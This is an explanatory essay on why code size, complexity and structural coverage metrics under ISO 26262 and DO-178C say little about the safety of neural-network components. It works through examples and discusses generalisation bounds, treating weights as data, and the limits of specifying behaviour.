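# Why software size metrics fail as assurance measures for learned components

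## What do code size, complexity and coverage show about ordinary software?

Functional safety engineering tries to stop electronic and software-controlled equipment from hurting people when it malfunctions. Its main standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2011 and revised it in 2018, and a third edition is under development, according to *ISO 26262*, a web page by LDRA, which makes software-testing tools. Developers of airborne software follow DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE finished in 2011 and aviation regulators recognised in 2013.

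Both documents assume that if people develop software with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failure falls to an acceptable level. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) states this premise for the automotive case. Engineers can then rely on evidence about how they built the program instead of measuring its failure rate directly. Much of this is code-level evidence, which comes from the program text. Reviewers read the code, tools check it for known faults, designers keep its parts small and simple, and testers record how much of it their tests run.

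The approach was developed for programs that people write line by line, but many newer functions, especially recognizing objects in camera images, use neural networks. A neural network is a long numerical formula. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a camera frame, and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the products and applies a small fixed function to the sum. The last layer might output a score for how likely the frame is to contain a pedestrian.

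An algorithm, not an engineer, sets the network's weights during training. It starts from arbitrary weights, runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it, then repeats the process many times. Goodloe writes in the NASA paper *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that "the data is the algorithm". A learned component is any part of a system whose behaviour comes from this kind of training. The inference code is the conventional program that loads the weights and does the arithmetic.

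Whether code-level evidence can vouch for a learned component depends on what it establishes about ordinary software, which is less than its prominence suggests.

### From a hazard to a tested program

Engineers developing automatic emergency braking begin with a hazard analysis, which lists what the system could do wrong and the driving situations in which that would hurt someone. One such event is braking hard on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind. This event yields a safety goal (the system must not brake without cause), which engineers refine step by step into requirements for the system, requirements for its hardware and software, a software architecture, a design for each small unit and finally code. In the V model, these steps form the left arm of a letter V, from top to bottom. Tests form the right arm, from single units at the bottom, through joined-up units and the complete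 program, to the vehicle at the top. Each level of testing checks the product against the requirements or design at the same height on the left, and reviewers check every refinement against the step above it. Engineers can therefore trace the code back to the hazard. Salay and Czarnecki point out that the V model assumes every level has a complete specification to check against.

A requirement's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest), determines how much rigour it needs. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales, which Ansys' *ISO26262* (2022), a software vendor's handbook, reproduces: the severity of the injury (S1 to S3), the likelihood of being in the driving situation (E1 to E4), and the difficulty of controlling the event (C1 to C3). The E scale does not measure how often the electronics fail. The standard's lookup table gives the same result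 as adding the three class numbers. A total of ten gives ASIL D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. If unwanted braking could kill (S3), in a situation drivers meet all the time (E4), and those involved could hardly avoid the crash (C3), the safety goal is ASIL D and the requirements derived from it inherit that level.

Aviation grades software by the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. Design Assurance Level (DAL) A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic. DAL E covers software whose failure would not affect safety, and it has no objectives. In the levels between, the number of objectives increases with the possible harm.

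A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on something a reviewer can inspect, such as a hazard log or test results, and it should explain how the evidence supports the claim. DO-178C lists objectives and leaves most of that reasoning implicit, so Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA project for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Their top claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Supporting claims include "High-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of system requirements". They observed that the reasoning from evidence to claim is hard to make out, and that the whole argument depends on a separate safety process and on the system requirements. If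 those requirements are wrong, code that fulfils them perfectly can still be unsafe.

### Measuring code and tests

Size metrics describe the program text. The plainest is the number of lines of code, and teams usually leave out blank lines and comments. Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, describes branching. An analyst draws a function as a graph whose nodes are steps and whose edges are the possible moves between them, and then computes

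complexity = E − N + 2,

where E is the number of edges and N the number of nodes. The result is the number of independent paths, each of which uses at least one edge that the others do not. Code without any branch scores 1.

Suppose the braking function contains one instruction: brake if A and (B or C). A means that an object is in the vehicle's path, B that the gap is below a minimum, and C that the gap is closing fast. If the whole test is one node, the graph has three nodes (test, brake, end) and three edges, so the complexity is 3 − 3 + 2 = 2. But a computer commonly evaluates the conditions one at a time and stops once the result is known. If each condition is its own node, the graph has five nodes and seven edges, so the complexity is 7 − 5 + 2 = 4. A numerical limit on complexity therefore means little until a team has decided how its tool counts conditions.

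Structural coverage measures the share of the program's structure that the tests exercise. For statement coverage, testers count the statements that ran. A single test in which A and B are true reaches every statement in the example. Branch coverage, which is similar to decision coverage in DO-178C, also requires each decision to be true in at least one test and false in another, so testers add a test in which A is false.

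Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter. The tests must enter and leave the program at every entry and exit point, give every decision both outcomes and every condition both values, and show that each condition can change the outcome independently of the others. Four tests do this for A and (B or C):

| Test | A | B | C | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
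| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes. Tests 1 and 3 isolate B in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate C. MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n separate conditions, whereas testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. That is four tests instead of eight here, and 11 instead of 1,024 with ten conditions, which is why the measure is practical.

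In this example, MC/DC catches a mistake that branch coverage can miss. If the programmer forgot C and wrote "A and B", tests 1 and 2 would still pass and would cover every statement and branch of the faulty code, but test 4 would fail. MC/DC can also miss mistakes. Suppose the requirement had been to brake when A holds and exactly one of B and C holds, and the programmer wrote "B or C" for the second part. All four tests would pass, because the mistake shows only when A, B and C are all true, and MC/DC does not require a test of that case.

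### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 and DO-178C set no number of lines below which safety-critical software qualifies for certification, although people commonly assume there is one.

Part 6 of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018), which covers software, lists "restricted size and complexity of software components" as one of nine principles for software architecture and highly recommends it at every ASIL. A footnote says "restricted" means to minimise in balance with other design considerations. Part 6 also highly recommends, at every ASIL, that coding guidelines enforce low complexity. It sets no threshold for either recommendation. The architectural principles are a list of alternatives, so developers choose a suitable combination and justify their choice.

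The standard's indicators of high complexity include heavily branched control flow, too many interfaces, difficulty in reaching the required test coverage, and "comprehensibility only to a few experts or only to project participants". Size matters to ISO because people have to understand the design. Restricting size is also only a small part of Part 6. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 software methods in the 2011 edition, from notations to fault injection, and only some of them carry over to a component trained on data.

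DO-178C does not limit lines of code or cyclomatic complexity either. It requires a coding standard that constrains complexity, as Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains, but it does not prescribe a particular standard, so any maximum function length in an aircraft program is the developer's choice.

NASA's *SWE-220* requires every software component that an agency project identifies as safety-critical to have a cyclomatic complexity of 15 or lower. The project manager or technical approval authority may review a component that exceeds this limit and grant a waiver with a written rationale. The limit triggers scrutiny, and a score of 14 does not by itself make a component acceptable.

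Both standards are more specific about coverage. DO-178C kept the coverage scheme of its predecessor, DO-178B. Verifysoft's *DO-178B Certifications for avionics software with Testwell CTC++ Test Coverage Analyzer* describes that scheme level by level.

| Measure | ISO 26262 Part 6, unit tests | DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Highly recommended at ASIL A and B, recommended at C and D | Levels A, B and C |
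| Branch or decision coverage | Recommended at ASIL A, highly recommended at B, C and D | Levels A and B |
| MC/DC | Recommended at ASIL A, B and C, highly recommended at D | Level A |

DO-178C makes each measure in its column an objective at the levels shown. ISO 26262 requires developers to measure structural coverage but lets them justify which measures they use, and it sets no required percentage. If coverage is too low, they must add tests or give a rationale, for example that the unexecuted lines are only for debugging or that someone has inspected them. Setting a low target without a rationale, or no target at all, counts as insufficient. At Level A, aviation developers must also examine the compiled machine code, since it can contain sequences with no counterpart in the source.

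The order of work matters as much as the coverage percentage. Testers first derive tests from the requirements, then check which code those tests didn't reach. Each gap needs investigating, since it may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code does something nobody asked for. A tester who fills the gap by reading the code and writing whatever test will run it raises the percentage but loses this information, because the new test is derived from the code instead of the requirements.

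### How good is the evidence?

Each measure stands in for something that engineers cannot observe directly. They prefer small components because a reviewer can read one, hold it in mind and notice what is wrong. They prefer low cyclomatic complexity partly because higher scores require more tests. A function that scores 15 needs at least 15 tests to exercise its independent paths. Longer and more tangled code also tends to contain more defects, so keeping it short and simple should leave fewer.

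The statistical argument is the weakest of these. NASA states in its guidance that studies have found a positive correlation between cyclomatic complexity and defects, particularly when program size is held constant, but it gives no figures and acknowledges some variability. Herraiz and Hassan write in *Beyond Lines of Code* that several decades of research have produced no consensus on which metrics best reflect the complexity of a piece of code, and they ask whether any of them improves on a simple count of lines.

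Long functions usually contain more branches, so a complexity score can predict defects only because it tracks length. Khaled El Emam and colleagues showed this effect in 2001 on a telecommunications system written in C++. Several object-oriented design metrics were associated with faults, but none of them was after the researchers controlled for class size. Davy Landman and colleagues later compared cyclomatic complexity with line count across 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions. They found only a moderate linear correlation for individual functions, so complexity is not just a measure of length. That leaves open whether complexity predicts faults after controlling for length, and El Emam's results give reason not to assume that it does.

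Even a measure that reliably predicted defects might not predict safety, because a defect affects safety only if it can contribute to a hazard. The FAA commissioned the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University to find a measure that would identify avionics too complex to assure. In *Definition and Measurement of Complexity in the Context of Safety Assurance*, Sheard, Konrad and colleagues (2017) started with size, in lines of code or architectural elements, but could not establish a clear link to safety. They then considered the work of reviewing a safety case, and counted the ways an error in one component can spread to another. For each point where errors can leave a component, their formula multiplies the number of failures that can get out by the number of places they can reach, then sums the results over all components and operating modes. A sensor that can send two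 kinds of error to three other components adds six to the total for each mode.

Sheard and colleagues then estimated how many potential propagations a certification team could review. Assuming staffing like that for the Boeing 787, about six people working on avionics for eight years, they put the limit between roughly 6,400 and 21,000. They call many of the numbers behind this estimate speculative, and the range deserves little weight. Their reason for abandoning line counts is more useful. The number of separate arguments people must check limits assurance, and a short program with many connections can require more arguments than a long, self-contained one.

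NASA's guidance on its complexity cap cites the 1999 loss of the Mars Polar Lander as a case of complex decision logic that nobody had fully tested. The review board that investigated the loss thought the most probable cause was a false touchdown signal, produced when the legs unfolded, which led the software to shut down the engines too early. The software requirements had not described the false signal, and lowering the code's complexity score would not have corrected that omission.

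Coverage has a better rationale, although its advocates present it as a second best. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, note that no one had defined objective test measures of software quality, and that statistical methods that work well for physical devices do not carry over to software. They attribute the reliance on structural coverage partly to this gap. Testing every possible input is also infeasible. Coverage helps testers judge whether they have done enough. It also helps them check whether the program does things it should not, which tests of requirements cannot settle alone. A line that no requirements-based test has run may contain a function that nobody specified.

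Coverage does less well at predicting how many faults a set of tests will find. In 2014 Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs by randomly selecting from each program's existing tests. They planted small artificial faults and counted how many each suite caught. Suites with higher coverage caught more, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among suites of equal size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was only low to moderate, and stricter forms of coverage predicted no better than simple ones. This result undermines any argument that infers few remaining faults from high coverage alone. It does not show that MC/DC is worthless in aviation, because artificial faults are an imperfect substitute for real ones and random suites differ from the requirements-based tests that DO-178C demands. Measuring coverage is still useful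 because low coverage alerts testers to code that their tests have not exercised.

None of these measures can reveal a wrong number in the code, either. Suppose the braking function decides that the gap is too small with the comparison "gap < 30", in metres. One test at 10 metres and another at 50 give complete statement coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC. Both tests would give the same results if the programmer had typed 20 or 45. Line count and cyclomatic complexity would not change either, because changing the number leaves the structure of the code the same. In ordinary software, engineers check for this error by testing just below and just above the boundary, at 29 and 31 metres, which they can do because a requirement states where the boundary should be.

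## What do these measures show when the software is a neural network?

The braking function contained one number, 30 metres, that neither size metrics nor coverage could check. A neural network consists almost entirely of such numbers, and no requirement states what any of them should be.

One example is a small network that reads handwritten digits. Its input is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. These feed 100 hidden units, the layer between input and output, which feed ten output units, one for each digit. The network's answer is the digit whose unit has the highest output. Each hidden unit has 784 weights and a bias, a constant added to the weighted sum of its inputs. Each output unit has 100 weights and a bias. Training sets the biases too, so they count as weights, and the total is 100 × 785 + 10 × 101 = 79,510. Researchers commonly train such networks on MNIST, a public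 set of 60,000 labelled digits. A misread digit would matter for safety if it came from a speed-limit sign.

### Thirteen lines of code

The hidden units apply a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A unit is on in the first case and off in the second. The inference code fits in 13 lines:

```
for each hidden unit j:
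    sum = bias1[j]
    for each input i:
        sum = sum + weight1[j][i] * input[i]
    if sum > 0:
        hidden[j] = sum
    else:
        hidden[j] = 0
for each output unit k:
    sum = bias2[k]
    for each hidden unit j:
        sum = sum + weight2[k][j] * hidden[j]
    output[k] = sum
```

The code has four loops and one "if", which make five two-way decisions. Cyclomatic complexity is one more than the number of decisions, so the code scores 6, well under NASA's limit of 15 for safety-critical components. A reviewer could read and understand the whole program in a few minutes.

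If the developers increase the hidden layer from 100 units to 100,000, the network has 79,500,010 weights, a thousand times as many as before. The code still has 13 lines and a complexity of 6, because the number of units is a value that the loops read. The scores also stay the same if someone overwrites every trained weight with a random number, although the network then picks the right digit only about one time in ten.

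A single test image can score 100% on all three coverage measures. The "if" runs 100 times for each image, once per hidden unit, so an image that switches at least one unit on and another off exercises both branches. Every loop starts and finishes in the same run. No decision combines several conditions, so MC/DC requires nothing beyond branch coverage. With random weights, about half the units are on for a typical image, so the useless network reaches full coverage as easily as the trained one.

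Suppose two sets of weights, one safe and one unsafe, run on the same inference code. A measure computed from the code alone gives the same result for both, so no threshold can separate them. Coverage depends slightly on the weights, since they determine which branch each unit takes, but almost any weights allow a perfect score.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports this in 15 networks for tasks that included driving, image recognition and malware detection. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of each network's Python code, and for most of the networks a single input was enough. The researchers then searched for inputs on which similar networks disagreed, and found thousands of errors. One driving network correctly steered left in one image but turned right into a guardrail when the image was slightly darker. Line coverage is a weaker measure than MC/DC, but the digit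 example shows that MC/DC would add little when the code has so few decisions.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) conclude in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that developers can meet DO-178C's structural coverage objectives for a network without learning much about it, because its behaviour lies in arrays of data. In ordinary software, an unexecuted line can expose an unwanted function. Unwanted behaviour in a network doesn't have its own line of code, so it can't be found this way. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, lists unintended behaviour and missing requirements among the things that coverage of a network cannot detect.

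According to Tesla's release notes, which appear in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, version 12 of the company's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, uses a single neural network on city streets. The network was trained on millions of video clips, "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code". Fortune (2024) described version 12 as the first to drop hand-written driving rules in favour of an end-to-end network. At a demonstration covered by InsideEVs, Elon Musk said that version 12 had none of version 11's explicit code for roundabouts.

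The 300,000 figure is Tesla's own and covers only part of the car's software. If it is right, the change was an enormous improvement by line count. During the same demonstration, however, the car slowed at a stop sign without halting and drove over the painted line. In version 11, a reviewer could in principle have found the rule for stop signs and compared it with traffic law. Version 12 has no such rule, and the behaviour may reflect the training examples. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of people in the company's data actually stop. None of this shows that version 12 is less safe than version 11, and the removal of 300,000 lines does not show that it is safer.

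### One branch for every unit

The 13-line version may score low because its loop runs one "if" for all 100 hidden units. A developer could instead write out each unit with its own sum and its own "if". With five lines per hidden unit and one per output, the program would have 510 lines and a complexity of 101, but it would compute exactly the same outputs. The developer could then meet NASA's limit by putting each unit in a separate function with a complexity of 2. Both measures therefore depend on how the developer chooses to write the network.

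Branch coverage now requires every hidden unit to be on for one test and off for another. Each image tests all 100 units at once. If each unit is on for a random half of the images, the expected number of units that have been in only one state after k images is 100 × 2^(1−k), which is about 0.2 for ten images and 0.006 for fifteen. A dozen or so images would therefore usually be enough. Units that are rarely on need more images, and a unit that no image can switch on amounts to dead code, which the developers would have to remove or justify. Each "if" still has only one condition, so the same images satisfy MC/DC.

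A network has far more possible combinations of on and off units than it has units. Each combination reduces the network to a different linear formula, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed number and adds up the results. With 100 units there are up to 2^100 combinations, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and fifteen images can produce at most fifteen of them. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 40 million billion years. A network could work when either of two units is on alone but fail when both are on, and tests that cover each unit separately may miss that failure.

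*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that MC/DC is almost intractable for ReLU networks because the branching possibilities grow exponentially with the number of neurons. That count covers combinations across the whole network. MC/DC, as DO-178C defines it, examines each decision separately and does not require testing every combination of decisions, so it remains easy to satisfy. The number of combinations does grow exponentially, but that growth measures how much MC/DC leaves untested.

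Cheng and colleagues also pointed out that if the units use a smooth function such as the arctangent instead of ReLU, the "if" disappears and one test satisfies MC/DC. The written-out network would then have a complexity of 1, apart from any branches inside the arctangent routine, but its 79,510 weights would still be unchecked. *DeepXplore*, by Pei and colleagues, defines coverage over neurons instead of code. Goodloe considers one such criterion, which requires the tests to activate every neuron, easy to meet and not very meaningful.

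### Counting weights instead of lines

Measuring a network's size by its number of weights instead would distinguish the original network from the one that is a thousand times larger, but it could not distinguish trained weights from random ones, because there are 79,510 in both cases.

A smaller network is not necessarily safer either. Cheng and colleagues trained several networks of different sizes on the same data to suggest manoeuvres on a motorway. They calculated the highest sideways speed that each network could suggest towards a lane occupied by another vehicle. This was about 0.5 metres per second for a network of 4 × 20 units, 2.1 for one of 4 × 25 and 1.7 for one of 4 × 50. The study covered only a handful of networks, but their safety did not follow their size.

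Learning theory offers a more serious reason to count weights. A network with more of them can fit more patterns, including accidental ones in the training data, so low error on those examples may not carry over to new ones. A generalisation bound limits how far the error can rise. Its classical form uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs for which some choice of weights could produce every possible assignment of yes/no labels. With n training examples, and d no larger than n, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

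true error ≤ training error + √(2d ln(en/d) / n) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The bound applies to yes/no questions, so suppose the network only has to decide whether a digit is a 7. With one output unit instead of ten, it has 78,601 weights. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) note in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that a neural network's VC dimension is typically at least the number of its weights, which puts d above the 60,000 training examples. Even at d = 60,000, the first square root is √2, so the bound guarantees only that the error rate is no higher than 141%, which is true of every classifier, including one that guesses.

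Mathematicians call such a bound vacuous. According to Dziugaite and Roy, classical bounds on MNIST become vacuous at 72 hidden units or fewer. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that, for a network with p weights and one hidden layer, the number of examples must be much larger than p ln p for the bound to be informative. For the digit network, p ln p is nearly 900,000. Yet networks of this kind read new digits well. The bound is vacuous because it must hold for every setting of the weights, including the worst, and so ignores which weights training found.

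Newer bounds do take the trained weights into account, and for them a kind of size matters. Suppose someone can describe a trained network in b bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data. There are at most 2^b such descriptions. For any one network fixed in advance, the probability that its error on n random examples understates its true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Multiplying this by 2^b covers all the candidates at once. Setting the product equal to δ and solving for ε gives

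true error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

At 32 bits per weight, the digit network takes about 2.5 million bits and the penalty is about 380 percentage points, which is vacuous again. If the developers could compress the network to 1,000 bits without losing accuracy, the penalty would be 7.6 points at 99% confidence. The formula now uses the number of bits needed to describe the weights instead of the number of weights.

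PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC is "probably approximately correct") apply to a probability distribution over networks instead of a single network. Their penalty depends on how far training moves this distribution from one the researchers fixed beforehand. Dziugaite and Roy used this method to calculate what they believed were the first informative bounds for networks with more weights than training examples.

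Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, applied both methods to a digit-reading network trained in the ordinary way and to a larger network that sorts small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They trained a second, simpler network for which a good bound was available. They then measured how often the two networks disagreed on images not used to train either, and added an upper limit on that disagreement to the bound. The resulting upper limits on the original network's error hold with 99% probability.

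| Basis of the limit | Digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights' values | Over 100 million % | Over 10²¹ % |
| Compression | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Random subset of the data | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| For comparison: error on test images | 0.50% | 5.84% |

For the "random subset" row, the researchers trained the simpler network on part of the data and used the rest as a test set, so the tightest limit in the table contains no measure of size. The compressed description for digits took up about 40 bytes, but that figure understates its size because it covers only the adjustments to a network that the researchers had already trained on a fifth of the data.

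The method now extends to much larger models. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (July 2026), Zhu, Alur and Kang calculated informative bounds for language models with billions of weights after further training on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy. They too counted only the change from an existing model, which they compressed nearly 15,000 times more than the standard method would.

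*Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) questions how to interpret such numbers. In one well-known compression bound, much of the total came from errors that the compression introduced, and the complexity term hardly changed with the amount of training data. A tight bound may therefore reflect a good compression scheme more than anything about the original network. A valid upper limit is still useful for assurance, whatever explains it.

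A bigger problem is that all these bounds assume the training examples and the inputs in service are independent random draws from the same source. A compression bound for a network trained on summer roads therefore gives no guarantee in snow. Zhu and colleagues can extend their guarantee to a new source of tasks only with labelled examples from that source, and the extended bound no longer includes the compression penalty. The bounds also limit only average error. A sign reader with an error rate of at most 3.45% could make all its errors on the same faded sign, and this would not show up in its weight count or description length.

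### Weights as configuration data

If the weights are data, perhaps developers could assure them as data. DO-178C recognises parameter data items, which are files such as configuration tables and databases that influence a program's behaviour without changing its executable code. Weights seem to fit that description. Developers would review and test the 13 lines as code, then check the weight file separately.

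Dmitriev and colleagues considered and rejected this approach. DO-178C would require developers to verify all behaviour that results from the file's contents. This is practical for a small set of simple parameters, but the researchers judge it impossible for a large network that people cannot interpret.

ISO 26262 has a comparable category, calibration data, for values that engineers set after building the software, such as an engine's idle speed. An annex to Part 6 calls for a specification of each value's purpose, valid range, units and known dependence on other values. Engineers can do this even when an engine has thousands of calibration values, because each value has a meaning. An entry in a fuel table, for example, might be the amount of fuel to inject at 2,000 revolutions per minute and half load. Engineers can measure the right amount on a test bench, and a mistake in that entry affects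 only nearby operating conditions.

A weight has no comparable specification. Suppose the weight from pixel 300 to hidden unit 17 is 0.0183. Nobody can look up what it should be, and a range check would accept many values that are wrong given the other weights. No single value is right, because if the developers exchange two hidden units along with all their weights, the network computes exactly the same function. The 100 hidden units alone allow about 9 × 10^157 equivalent arrangements. Only the complete set of weights can be right or wrong, and the developers have to examine what the network does to find out which it is, although the data check was supposed to answer that question.

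For any one image, engineers can use calculus to find how a small change in any weight affects the output, and training relies on that calculation. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) therefore overstates the problem when it calls tracing the effect of a single parameter on the output impossible. Engineers instead lack a requirement against which to check that effect. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, all from the autonomous-flight company Xwing, describe the difficulty more accurately in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023). They write that the exact parameters matter at least as much as the code that processes them, and that people cannot directly understand those parameters.

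Some data checks are still useful. The ISO 26262 annex lists error-detecting codes and redundant storage as ways to catch unintended changes to calibration data, and both work equally well for weights. They can show that the file in the vehicle is identical to the one the developers approved, but not that the developers were right to approve it.

### Assuring the inference code

Code-level evidence can still establish that the inference code computes the trained function correctly on the computer in the vehicle or aircraft. The trained weights and the network's formula exactly specify the correct output for every input, whether or not that output is safe, so the tester can compare the program's results with those of a trusted reference version.

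This code can contain real faults. Suppose the inner loop stops one step early and leaves out pixel 784, in the bottom right corner. That pixel is normally blank in a digit image, so its contribution is zero, and a test with an ordinary image would cover every branch and pass despite the fault. A reviewer might notice the wrong loop limit, and a test image with a bright corner would expose it. Short, simple code helps here as it does in any other program. It also makes timing easier to predict, because the program performs the same 79,400 multiplications for every image.

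Moving a network from the computers used to train it to the target hardware can introduce further errors. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, describes this step in detail. Training software and flight software may handle unusual cases, encode the input or interpret the same setting differently. The order in which a computer adds numbers can also change the result. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gets 1.00, because it rounds away each small number. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. Parallel processors often change the order of addition to save time. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the network's answer when two outputs are almost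 equal.

Developers may also quantize the network, which means storing its weights as small whole numbers to save memory and time. Eight bits allow 256 values, which are about 0.008 apart when spread evenly between −1 and 1, so a weight of 0.0183 becomes 0.0157. Cima and colleagues warn that changes made after training can significantly alter a network's behaviour. Developers therefore need to measure accuracy again on the target hardware, along with memory use and worst-case running time. The hardware can be difficult to assure too. Graphics processors are fast enough for large networks, but their manufacturers keep much of the design and driver software secret.

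Cofer's outline of AS6983, then a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, divides the work in the same way. Developers first verify the trained model, including its response to unfamiliar inputs. They then implement it, verify the implementation by traditional methods and show that it preserves the model's properties. If the trained model misreads a faded 80 on a speed-limit sign as 30, a correct implementation will too.

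## Which requirements of ISO 26262 and DO-178C still apply to a learned component?

Developers can apply both standards to the inference code as they would to any other program. The standards are harder to apply to the trained model, because a rule about variable names needs source code and a code review needs code that a person can follow. A test, however, needs only an input and a known right answer.

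### Sorting the techniques in ISO 26262

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) counts 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the standard. Of these, 34 concern single units, and the paper examines whether developers could apply them to a machine-learning component. It assumes that programmers still write the architecture and that learning happens only inside individual units.

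Some of the 34 techniques carry over unchanged, mostly because they treat the unit as a black box, as boundary-value testing does. Fault injection also carries over, although it requires testers to reach inside the unit and break connections or change weights at random. Other techniques need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers step through the code by hand. About 40% of the 34 do not apply at all, and the share is roughly the same among the highly recommended techniques. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a trained model.

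The following year Salay and Czarnecki went through Part 6 requirement by requirement, with these results for a trained model:

| Type of requirement | Does it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coding guidelines and design principles | No | They address someone writing a program |
| Safety requirements | Adapted | Developers can specify only part of the behaviour, so they must specify the data too |
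| Design notation | Yes | Diagrams and formulas can describe layers and training |
| Error detection and handling | Mostly | Range checks work as before, but plausibility checks need a partial specification |
| Walk-through and inspection | Only if people can interpret the model | Reviewers do both by hand |
| Formal verification | Adapted | A proof needs a stated property |
| Unit tests | Mostly | Tests based on requirements reach only as far as the partial specification |
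| Structural coverage | Adapted | Developers would have to measure it over the model instead of the code |
| Test environment close to the real one | Yes | Networks may be more sensitive to differences than programs are |

The design principles probably account for most of the 40%. The standard lists ten of them, including limited use of pointers and no unconditional jumps, and 40% of 34 is about 14.

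In their 2018 assessment, Salay and Czarnecki ruled out back-to-back testing, in which testers give a design model and the finished code the same inputs and compare the results. This looks too strict, because developers can run the same comparison between a trained network and the version that runs on the vehicle's computer.

### Specification and readability

Salay and Czarnecki traced the losses to two obstacles: nobody can fully specify what the component should do, and nobody can interpret the trained model. To compare the damage, they scored how much of the standard's verification and testing survives each obstacle alone. Verification here means reviewing or analysing the design and code, and testing means running it. For each ASIL a,

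S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over all methods m of one kind. R(m, a) is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at ASIL a and 1 if it recommends it. C(m) is 1 if developers can still use the method and 0 otherwise. For example, if the standard highly recommended two methods and recommended a third, and developers could no longer use one of the highly recommended methods, the score would be (2 + 1) / (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.6. The published scores are averages over the four ASILs.

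| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, but no interpretable model | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Interpretable model, but no specification | 0.50 | 0.52 |

For a neural network, the lack of a specification is at least as serious a problem as its unreadability. Unreadability rules out three quarters of the verification methods but almost none of the testing. The lack of a specification rules out about half of both, because a tester who does not know the right answer cannot tell whether a test has passed.

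A network that recognizes pedestrians usually has both problems. The study gives no score for that case, but a method that one problem rules out cannot become usable when the other is added, so the scores can be no higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. These numbers are only a rough guide, because they depend on the researchers' judgement of each method and weight methods by the standard's recommendations instead of by how many faults each one finds.

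### What is a pedestrian?

A specification of "pedestrian" could start with a sufficient condition, which guarantees that anything meeting it is a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki offer a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected. This misses a person in a wheelchair, or one whose head is hidden behind a parked van. A necessary condition, such as being less than eight feet (2.4 metres) tall, excludes anything that fails it, but dogs and dustbins also meet this one. Adding more conditions does not solve the problem, because "leg" and "head" are as hard to define in terms of pixels as "pedestrian".

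Developers train a network on examples because they cannot write a specification that covers every possible input. The examples do not replace that specification, since they cover only the inputs in the training set. Training also does not count as verification, because it only fits the model to those same examples.

Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose two partial substitutes. Developers would specify the data, with more examples where mistakes are more dangerous. They would also write the strongest partial specification they can, such as the height limit, and could use it to check the network's outputs while the car is driving. Some partial specifications are invariants, which require the output to stay the same when the input changes in a certain way. If F is the network and g is the change, then F(g(x)) should equal F(x) for every image x. In their example, g moves the image's content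 one pixel to the right.

Even this modest rule is wrong as it stands. If one shift never changes the answer, then repeated shifts never change it either, even after the original picture has left the frame and only blank pixels remain. A network that satisfied the rule exactly would therefore give every image the same answer as a blank one. Developers would need to limit the rule to shifts that keep the person in view and specify how much of the person must be visible.

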